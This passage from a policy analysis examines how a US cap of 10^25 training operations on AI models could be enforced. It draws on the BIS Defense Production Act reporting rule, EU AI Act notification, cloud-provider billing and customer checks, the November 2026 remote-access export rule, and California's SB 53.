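The order based these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law from 1950 that lets the president direct parts of industry in support of national defence. Congress had not passed a law specifically to require the reports. Section 705 of the Act authorises the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", and to require records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, as needed to administer the Act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. An earlier executive order had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them on to BIS.

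In the Federal Register, BIS explained why its study of the defence industry required information about AI models. It argued that manufacturers of weapons, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software were already building AI into their products and would need the most advanced models to remain competitive. BIS said the government therefore needed to know which companies could make such models, whether the models were reliable enough for military use, and whether a foreign power could steal or sabotage them. It added that adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons, so the government also needed to know about the models' dangerous abilities.

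Critics, including Republicans in Congress, objected that the Act is meant to secure military supplies and that the administration was using it to regulate commercial software. The objection is strongest against the requirement to report red-team results. A study of industrial capacity is normally a survey of limited duration, but BIS proposed indefinite quarterly reports that would cover, among other things, whether commercial products might deceive their users. A court would also have been less inclined to accept the government's reading of the Act after June 2024, when the Supreme Court ended courts' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

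BIS had a stronger legal case for collecting the compute information, because industrial surveys usually cover how many companies can produce something, with what equipment and on what schedule. It could probably have defended the register of clusters even if it had lost on the safety tests. No court ruled on either question before the order was revoked.

A cap, however, would need its own reporting statute. Section 705 covers information for administering the Defense Production Act, which does not include prosecuting someone for training too large a model. The Act also keeps the reported information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. Congress could avoid both obstacles by writing a reporting duty into the law that sets the cap.

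Section 705 of the Act is also temporary. Four of the Act's provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), but the rest, including section 705, expired on 30 September 2025. Congress did not renew them until November, so any reporting rule based on section 705 would have had no authority for about six weeks. Congress first extended the provisions to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service described a bill, H.R. 7688, that would extend the Act by another five years.

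### The survey, the revocation and what replaced them

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin collecting information. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The survey therefore could not identify developers BIS did not already know about. The proposed rule would instead have required every company above the thresholds to report without being asked. The survey's findings are not public because of the Act's confidentiality provision.

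BIS accepted comments on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never issued a final rule. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order another survey without asking Congress, as long as the Act is in force.

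No mandatory federal requirement replaced it. The nearest successor is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It contains no compute threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can carry out cyberattacks and other cyber operations. Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

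The process begins too late to help enforce a cap, because the government can test a model only after the developer has done most or all of the training. An official who found that a model was very good at breaking into computers would still not know whether training it had taken 10^25 operations or 10^27. The process would also not cover a model that was poor at hacking, however much compute its training had used.

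Participation is also optional. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers might decline to take part, that the government might define covered models too narrowly, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently pressure a developer it knows about, but it has no routine way to learn of a training run.

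An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, but did not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House declined to say who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

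On 29 September, six technology companies signed a one-page White House accord promising internal controls on their models during training and deployment, outside audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) stresses that these commitments are voluntary, and its summary does not mention compute. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group created on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI by the start of February 2027.

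### Fitting the design to a 10^25 cap

If Congress enacted a cap at 10^25 operations and revived the BIS rule unchanged to enforce it, the duty to report runs above 10^26 would apply only to developers who had already exceeded the cap tenfold. Hardly any of them would report themselves, and individuals might not have to. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government could not convict a gambler for refusing to register as one, because registering would have incriminated him. Companies cannot claim this protection, but the BIS rule also covered individuals. A reporting threshold well below the cap would avoid this problem because the reports would concern legal training.

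The register of clusters fails for a different reason. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would take to do 10^25 operations, assuming each H100 does 10^15 operations a second.

| H100s | Peak rate (operations a second) | At peak | At 60% utilisation | At 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 28 hours | 46 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 12 days | 19 days | 29 days |
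| 1,000 | 10^18 | 116 days | 193 days | 289 days |
| 500 | 5 × 10^17 | 231 days | 386 days | 579 days |

BIS chose a cluster threshold that suited its model threshold. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at peak, or a month at 40% utilisation, while a much smaller one would need most of a year. At 40% utilisation, the same 100,000 H100s could exceed a cap of 10^25 in about three days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could exceed it in about a month without having to register.

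A better cluster threshold would be based on the longest training run the enforcer is worried about. If that is a year, the threshold should be about 5 × 10^17 operations a second, 200 times lower than the BIS figure. Anyone below it would need more than a year to reach the cap, even at 60% utilisation. A developer willing to train for longer could still break the cap without registering, but its chips and probably its methods would be out of date by the time it finished. The rule should count each chip at its fastest number format for training, which would set the threshold at about 250 H100s rather than 500. It should also apply to the total across an owner's clusters, or a company could keep ten unregistered clusters of 200 chips each.

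A register this broad would include universities, drug companies and many other businesses that don't intend to train a large language model. Five hundred H100s cost perhaps $15 million, which is a large purchase but not a rare one. BIS expected its rule to take no more than 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or at least 330 hours each on average, which would be too much to require of a university department. Small owners would need a much lighter duty, such as an annual form giving the chips' location, number, type and main uses and how they are connected, with an update within two weeks of any large purchase or sale.

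A broader register would also be a more attractive target for spies and thieves, because it would show where most of the country's AI chips are. BIS described even its much smaller data collection as extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store the data.

Developers should have to notify the government before starting any training run they expect to exceed 10^24 operations, a tenth of the cap, rather than report on a fixed schedule. A run of that size takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. Notifying on reaching 10^24 would be too late for the largest clusters, because 100,000 H100s would get from there to the cap in under three days. The notice should include the planned total, the counting method, the cluster and the expected dates. A developer that wants to exceed the declared total should have to file a new notice first.

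Developers would then have to report often enough during a run for the enforcer to act before the run reaches the cap. A developer with 10,000 H100s that has used 6 × 10^24 operations could reach 10^25 in another 8 to 12 days, so weekly totals would give the enforcer time to intervene, but monthly totals might not. An entire run on 100,000 H100s could fit between two weekly reports, so owners of clusters that large would have to send daily totals or wait for approval before starting. These reports would help only if developers and owners gave honest totals.

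### The European duty to notify

The European Union already requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, the same figure as the proposed American cap. They must do so without delay, and at most two weeks after the model passes that threshold or it becomes known that it will. In the notification, a developer can argue that its model is an exception and does not pose the systemic risk that the AI Act presumes. The Commission can reject that argument. It can also designate an unreported model as posing systemic risk, including after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

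Tying the deadline to the model rather than to a calendar date removes the three-month blind spot in the BIS proposal. In its guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins, since they plan runs of this size in advance. The Commission should therefore normally learn of a model during training or earlier.

A company that approved a run on Monday and started it on Tuesday using 100,000 H100s could pass 10^25 operations on Friday, with ten days left of the two weeks it has to notify. That does little harm in Europe, but a cap would need the notice before the run. The Commission's 30% tolerance for errors is also a problem, because a developer whose honest estimate fell just short of the threshold would send no notice even if the true figure was above it.

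Developers have had to notify the Commission since August 2025, but it could not enforce this duty for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and information, test a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine those who refuse. A developer must keep documentation for the Commission that includes the training compute, the training time and how it calculated them. The Commission can therefore ask for the figures behind a notification, which the BIS proposal left to the agency's discretion.

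These powers apply to models and their developers, and the AI Act has no register of clusters. The Commission learns about a model from its developer, publications, rivals or the press. The duty also applies only if the model reaches the European market, wherever the developer is based. A company that trained a model with 10^26 operations in Texas and used it only for its own research there would probably have no obligations to the Commission, even though an American cap would make that run a crime.

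## Customer checks and usage records at cloud providers

The European Commission depends mostly on developers to announce their own models. But when a developer rents chips, the cloud provider has its own billing records. Since 2024, American officials and legislators have written three sets of rules that draw on what providers know: a Commerce Department proposal about foreign customers, a California bill, and an export rule that took effect in November 2026. None of them would catch an American company that rents chips in the United States and trains a model with slightly more than 10^25 operations.

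### What a provider already knows

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues used published privacy policies and conversations with cloud providers to work out what data the industry holds.

| Type of data | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
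| Billing | Number and type of chips, network setup, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster activity | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, usually by running less efficiently |
| Machine activity | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, usually by running less efficiently |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

The billing records are the most useful for enforcing a cap, because the provider creates them itself. The provider also knows the network layout, so it can tell whether a customer's 5,000 chips can exchange data fast enough to train one model together. Some customers rent "bare metal", meaning whole machines on which they install all the software. The provider then cannot easily read how busy each chip is, but it still runs the network and can measure traffic and power use from outside.

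Identity is the weak point of customer checks, because a developer with millions of dollars to spend can set up a new company to rent the chips. Heim and colleagues suggest copying the "enhanced due diligence" that banks carry out on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on who ultimately owns a company. Such checks cost too much to run on everyone, but few customers rent enough chips to need them.

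### Recognising a training run

The provider doesn't normally see a customer's code or data, so it has to infer what the chips are doing. Heim and colleagues begin with scale. A customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network is probably planning a large training run, and the length of the rental shows how big that run could be.

Activity data can then narrow down what a cluster is being used for. During large-scale training, the chips work at a fairly constant rate and the machines exchange data in regular patterns, which depend on how the developer has divided the model across the machines. Little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A cluster that serves a finished model to the public receives questions and sends answers all day, and its load usually rises and falls with demand.

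Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite researchers who trained a classifier on a Massachusetts Institute of Technology dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, or computing tasks, on AI chips. It was 95% accurate at telling apart ten model architectures, but distinguishing training from other uses is a different problem. In most of this research, scientists ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, so the data were tidier than a commercial provider's would be.

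If illegal runs were rare, even a classifier that is right 95% of the time would produce mostly false flags. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 large workloads a year, ten of which are illegal training runs. The classifier would flag nine or ten of the illegal runs and about 50 legal workloads, so about five out of six flags would be false.

Heim and colleagues make workload classification one step in a longer process. The provider lists the hardware setups that could train a very large model, runs known workloads on them, and uses the results to set thresholds or train a classifier. It then checks the identity of anyone who requests one of those setups and has the customer declare what it will be used for. The provider compares the declaration with the classifier's result, and staff investigate when the two disagree or the result is uncertain.

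A customer can try to disguise training by using unusual number formats, sending extra traffic to the internet or deliberately running the chips inefficiently. Heim and colleagues argue that the lost efficiency may make this too expensive for runs that cost tens of millions of dollars, but that is doubtful under a cap of 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size needs about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, or $14 million at $2 an hour. Wasting a fifth of the time would add less than $4 million, which is little compared with what an illegal model might earn.

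Heim and colleagues also warned that the signs of training would change as methods changed. In reinforcement learning, for example, chips generating a model's attempts at a task do the same work as chips answering customers' questions, so a provider could mistake a large part of training for ordinary use.

The size of a customer's rental is a weaker filter at 10^25 operations than at the 10^26 threshold of Executive Order 14110, which Heim and colleagues had in mind. Far more customers can rent the 3,200 H100s that would reach 10^25 operations in three months than can rent the tens of thousands needed to reach 10^26 in the same time.

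### Adding up a customer's compute

A provider can add up the compute each customer received without knowing what the chips were doing. That total is an upper limit on the compute used by any training run the customer did on the provider's chips. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, apply the hardware count (chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation) to everything a customer rented.

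A customer that rents 4,000 H100s for 90 days could perform 3.1 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, or 1.2 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation. The lower figure would still exceed a cap of 10^25 if all of it went into one model, but not if it were split evenly between two. Billing records therefore can't prove a breach, but they can rule one out. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak needs 2.8 million hours to perform 10^25 operations, or half that in 8-bit format. A provider can clear any customer that has rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours, unless the customer also has chips elsewhere.

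Regulators should be careful with rules of thumb that relate chip use to training compute. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But multiplying the number of chips by the H100's 16-bit rate, the running time and the utilisation gives almost 1.6 × 10^26 operations for that cluster. By the same calculation, about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26.

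Avellar and Grunewald designed their "compute provisioning audit" for export controls. They had in mind a rule, which did not exist when they wrote, that would limit how much compute foreign providers could sell to certain customers if they wanted American chips. The audit has four steps:

1. The provider collects its records of which chips it allocated to whom, along with billing or usage records, and links them to a unique identifier for each customer. It includes utilisation or power readings if it has them.
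2. It calculates each customer's compute with the formula. If it did not measure utilisation, it applies a default figure to the billed chip-hours or estimates the compute from power use.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and checks the result against the total chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends each customer's total to BIS or an accredited auditor, with the supporting records.

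The provider does almost all of this, so the procedure is closer to a self-report than an audit unless someone else inspects the records. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit independent auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. They rate the method's effectiveness as medium and consider the method relatively invasive. They suggest limiting it to customers in high-risk countries who use more than a certain number of chip-hours.

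The default utilisation figure could hide a breach. If the provider assumed 40% and the customer achieved 60%, a recorded total of 8 × 10^24 operations would really be 1.2 × 10^25. Checking jobs against billed hours in step 3 would reveal a job missing from a customer's total, but not chips that the provider used itself and never billed. The schedule is also too slow for a cap, since the regulator might not hear until July about a run that finished in January.

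### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers check their foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training runs. The rule drew on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers anonymously, and Executive Order 14110, which added the reports on AI training.

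Each provider would have needed a written customer identification programme and would have had to certify it to the department every year. It would have had to establish whether a customer or its owners were foreign and, for foreign customers, collect and verify details such as names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the internet addresses from which they used the service. Many American providers also sell through foreign resellers, which rent capacity from them and rent it out again, and they would have had to make sure that these resellers ran equivalent checks.

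The provider would also have had to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department left the exact technical conditions for later, but the executive order's interim threshold was 10^26 operations on a very large cluster. The report would have included the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would have been due within 15 days of the provider learning of the training, or within 30 days if the customer had rented through a reseller. A customer with 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation does about 5 × 10^24 operations in 15 days, half the proposed cap, and passes the cap of 10^25 in 30 days.

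The penalties would have come from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is larger. Wilful violators face fines of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. Renting the computing power for a run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $140 million, so a provider that hid one could have faced a civil penalty of about $280 million. The department could also have restricted or banned accounts linked to cyberattacks, but Heim and colleagues point out that it had no explicit power to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a model that somebody might misuse later.

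The department appears never to have issued a final rule. When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, he removed the basis for the training reports but left in place his own 2021 order, which covers the identity checks.

The proposal's main problem for a domestic cap is that it covered only foreign customers. An American company training on rented chips would have reported its own runs under Executive Order 14110, and the government would have had nothing from the provider to compare with the report. The government cannot easily use the 1977 law to cover domestic customers, since its powers concern dealings with foreigners. Heim and colleagues conclude that using providers to oversee domestic developers would probably require new legislation.

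### SB 1047 and domestic customers

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered American customers too. Most of it concerned developers, but one section would have imposed duties on anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak rate of at least 10^20 operations a second. These duties would have applied when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train.

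The operator would have had to identify the customer, record its means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It would have had to repeat these checks each time the customer sought that much compute again. It would also have had to log the internet addresses from which the customer used the cluster, keep records for seven years, and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

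The enforcer of a cap would most want to copy the shutdown duty. The bill was weak for this purpose because nobody had to tell the government anything unless the state's attorney general asked, and an attorney general who didn't suspect a run would have had no reason to ask. The fines for operators were also small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation, up to $100,000 for later ones, and up to $10 million in total for related violations. An operator could have earned $140 million from a run that it failed to check.

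Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost and might give the public a false sense of security. These objections concerned the bill's threshold, not its duties on cluster operators.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Under American export controls, companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo cannot freely buy advanced AI chips. Until recently, they could rent the same chips from a data centre in a third country. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that export rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and confirmed this in 2014.

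In November 2026, BIS changed its approach and announced a rule meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips (BIS, 2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, one of these companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

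TPP multiplies a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 scores about 15,800 in either 16-bit or 8-bit format, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in BIS's earlier cluster threshold. TechCrunch calculated that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). At 40% utilisation in 16-bit format, 750 H100s would take just over a year to do 10^25 operations, so a threshold of 12 million TPP suits a 10^25 cap far better than SB 1047's 10^20 operations a second.

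The rule also requires suppliers to ask whether a data centre's customers belong, directly or through other companies, to a firm in a restricted country, and to keep records of the answers. If the data centre won't provide the information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that a licence is also needed when someone else uses the computing power to train models for a restricted company, and that data centres already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days to get one.

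BIS may not have the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule appears to expand the agency's powers, and that BIS had earlier supported a bill to regulate remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. If Congress enacted a cap, it could avoid this problem by giving the enforcer explicit power over rented compute.

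The rule's threshold is based on how much capacity a customer can use at once, not on its total use over time. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s without triggering the rule and pass 10^25 operations in less than 14 months. It could also rent 700 from each of two unconnected data centres. An American company with no foreign parent could rent any number.

### What a domestic version would need

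A domestic law would have to cover American customers, and the provider would have to find out who controls them. Otherwise a developer could reach 10^25 operations by renting through five subsidiaries, each using 1.4 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation, without any of them standing out. The November rule's approach of tracing each customer to its ultimate parent would in principle prevent this, but American ownership is hard to check. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted domestic companies from a federal duty to report their owners, so providers would have to rely largely on documents from their customers.

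Providers would also have to track each customer's cumulative use. A workable trigger for reporting is 700,000 H100-hours in a year, which comes to 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, the same point at which developers should have to notify the government. Even at the 8-bit peak, a customer would have done only half the cap by then. But 80 H100s running all year would also reach the trigger, and they would need about ten years to reach the cap. Reports should therefore include the customer's current chip count as well as its total, so that the regulator can ignore slow users. Heim and colleagues also want providers to estimate both the rate and the total, because a high rate can reveal a customer who is splitting a run among several providers.

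Someone has to add up each customer's totals from different providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose a platform where providers share information, similar to the arrangements that let American banks warn each other about suspected fraud. It would be simpler for each provider to send its totals to the regulator, with a tax number or other common identifier for each customer. Providers also have good reasons not to exchange this information directly, because they compete with one another and several compete with their customers.

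The reports also have to arrive in time to stop a run. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse to supply the compute for a very large run until the customer proves it has notified the government. Under a cap, the provider could compare the customer's running total with the total in the notice, and suspend the account if the customer went over without filing a new one. This works even when the provider cannot tell what the chips are doing, as long as each customer has to declare how many chip-hours are for training and how many for other work. A customer could still make a false declaration, but it would have to do so before the run, and the provider could check the declaration against the activity data.

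### Privacy, cost and trade secrets

The privacy objection to the 2024 proposal was strong because the proposal would have required checks on all foreign customers, however little they rented. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications warned that this would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and American providers' competitiveness. A rule for enforcing a cap can exempt almost all customers. Somebody who rented eight H100s around the clock for a year would use about 70,000 H100-hours, a tenth of the trigger above. The customers still covered would nearly all be companies, and privacy laws mostly protect individuals.

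Foreign companies may still distrust American providers. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. They suggest that providers could protect privacy better by keeping the data themselves and reporting only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But this leaves the decision to report with a company that earns money from the run. Also, if a customer had spread its work among several providers, no single one would have grounds for suspicion.

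The totals should add little cost, since providers already calculate most of them for billing. Classifying workloads and investigating owners would cost more, and Heim and colleagues worry that this would favour the largest providers, which can spread the expense over more customers. They suggest that the government support common standards and open-source tools. Investigations would be affordable at the scale that matters for a cap, since even one costing $50,000 would add less than half a percent to the cost of a $14 million rental.

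Developers have a stronger objection about trade secrets. A customer's chip-hours can reveal how large its next model will be and roughly when training will end. The cloud provider already has this information, but a regulator's database would hold it for every large customer in the country, and a leak would be valuable to rivals and foreign governments. Confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's code and data even from the machine's owner, might eventually let customers prove a few facts about a run without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use.

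Customers could also move to providers abroad. Heim and colleagues think this kind of oversight will eventually need international agreement. Until then, the November rule partly addresses the problem. Foreign data centre operators want American chips, so Congress could require them to report on their large American customers as a condition of sale.

### Developers that supply their own compute

These checks depend on the provider and the developer being different companies. When a developer trains on its own hardware, there is no customer to identify and no invoice to check. Google trains its models in its own data centres, Meta has built large clusters of its own, and xAI trained Grok 4 on Colossus, a large cluster it built for itself.

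Heim and colleagues want the duties to apply to internal computing as well, so that a company cannot escape them by claiming it has no customers. That would force companies to keep records, but a developer with its own data centre would still be reporting on itself. An employee could hide a run by leaving its chip-hours out of both the usage records and the total that the provider is supposed to check them against.

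Close partnerships between providers and AI developers create a milder form of the same problem. In 2024 Heim and colleagues cited Microsoft's investment in OpenAI and Amazon's in Anthropic. Such a provider earns money from renting out compute and also gains if the customer's model succeeds, so cutting off the customer would hurt its own investment. Heim and colleagues suggest rules to keep providers independent of their customers, limits on the closest partnerships, and licences that a provider could lose for false reporting.

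For companies that provide their own computing power, the proposed measures are whistleblower schemes, direct inspections and a register of chip sales and transfers. An inspector could use the register to find out how many chips a company should have, a figure that would otherwise come from an invoice.

Developers can also split a training run between their own chips and rented ones. A company could do 8 × 10^24 operations on its own chips, copy the partly trained model to a rented cluster and do another 4 × 10^24 there. The provider would truthfully report usage well below the cap.

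Checks on cloud customers would therefore miss many of the largest runs, but they could cover start-ups, university groups and foreign developers that rent their chips. These customers matter more under a cap of 10^25 than under one of 10^26, because renting enough compute to break the lower cap costs about $14 million, and breaking the higher one costs ten times as much.

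## California's compute threshold

Checks on cloud customers miss developers that train on their own chips, so a government has to get information from those developers directly. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, has imposed duties on developers based on their training compute since 1 January 2026. The law doesn't forbid training at any scale, but it is the closest working American example of a rule that depends on counting operations. It doesn't require developers to report their counts to the state.

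### Who falls under the law

The enacted text, which the bill-tracking site behind GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces, relies on three definitions:

- A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many kinds of task.
- A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use that much compute on it.
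- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The operations count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer that pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then uses 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has therefore trained a frontier model, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The BIS proposal did not specify whether such a model would be covered.

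The statute leaves most of the other counting disputes unresolved. It has no rule for counting synthetic data, abandoned experiments or the teacher model in distillation, and it specifies no method of calculation or margin of error. The law doesn't cover specialised models, such as one trained only on protein sequences, however much compute their training used.

Few companies meet the definitions. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26 operations, and that most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute test and the revenue test. Because of the revenue test, a start-up with $2 billion from investors and hardly any sales could rent the chips for a run of 10^26 operations, for about $140 million, without counting as a large frontier developer.

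### What each developer must do

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report when deploying a new or substantially modified model | Yes | Yes |
| Include summaries of risk assessments in that report | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |
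| Avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
| Pay civil penalties for breaking the disclosure rules | No | Yes |

The safety framework is a public document that describes how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

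A basic transparency report contains the developer's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages, types of output and intended uses, and any restrictions on use. It does not include training compute, the chips used or the dates of the training run.

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large frontier developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents without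 naming the companies.

### What the state does not learn

SB 53 does not require a developer to report its compute total, or to register or declare that the law applies to it. The developer adds up its own operations and decides whether the total exceeds 10^26. If it publishes a safety framework to comply with SB 53, the state can infer that it considers itself a frontier developer, but can't tell whether it used 1.2 × 10^26 operations or 5 × 10^26.

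A company that stays silent gives the state even less information. Suppose a developer uses 1.3 × 10^26 operations but records 9 × 10^25 because it leaves out the compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. It publishes and files nothing, so to the state it looks the same as a company that has never trained a large model. The state would need a leak, an outside estimate or a separate investigation to discover the omission.

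The ban on false statements would do little to help enforce a compute cap. It covers statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its framework. A press release that understated a model's training compute would not clearly violate the ban, which also exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The timing also suits disclosure better than prevention. A developer becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a run it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so a newcomer with enough revenue must have a safety framework from that point. But a company that already has a framework can start another run without telling anyone. The transparency report is due when the company deploys the model, meaning makes it available to a third party. A company that used a model only for its own research would never have to publish a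 report on it.

These gaps matter less for a transparency law than they would for a cap. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and government bodies check the claims. Most leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before the law required it, and they have little reason to hide that their models are large, unlike a developer that had broken a cap.

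### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees could tell the state what developers omit from their filings. SB 53 protects covered employees who report, with reasonable cause, a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate. A large frontier developer must also let employees report anonymously inside the company, update those who do every month on any investigation, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

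If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue, ask the court for an immediate order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

The law's additional whistleblower rights extend only to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. The engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, and knows how many chip-hours a run took, probably doesn't qualify. California's general whistleblower statute still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of law, but doesn't provide the additional rights.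 An enforcer of a cap would want those rights to cover infrastructure, training and finance staff, because they are the people who can expose a false compute total.

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false statement or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to recover the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have duties but face no penalty under this clause, although the attorney general might pursue them under California's general ban on unlawful business practices.

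A $1 million penalty is less than 1% of the cost of renting chips for a run of 10^26 operations. It may be enough to make a company publish a document it has already written, but it would not deter a company from breaking a cap. SB 53 also contains no power to stop a training run.

### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Many companies build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If a company fine-tunes a model that someone else trained with more than 10^26 operations, the model is still a frontier model, but it is less clear whether the company becomes a frontier developer.

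Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the statute seems to count the original training. He thinks either answer leads to a bad outcome:

- If inherited compute counts, the law could apply to companies far from its intended targets. Airbnb uses Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, extensively. If it fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer.
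- If inherited compute does not count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open models and offer products close to the frontier with little oversight.

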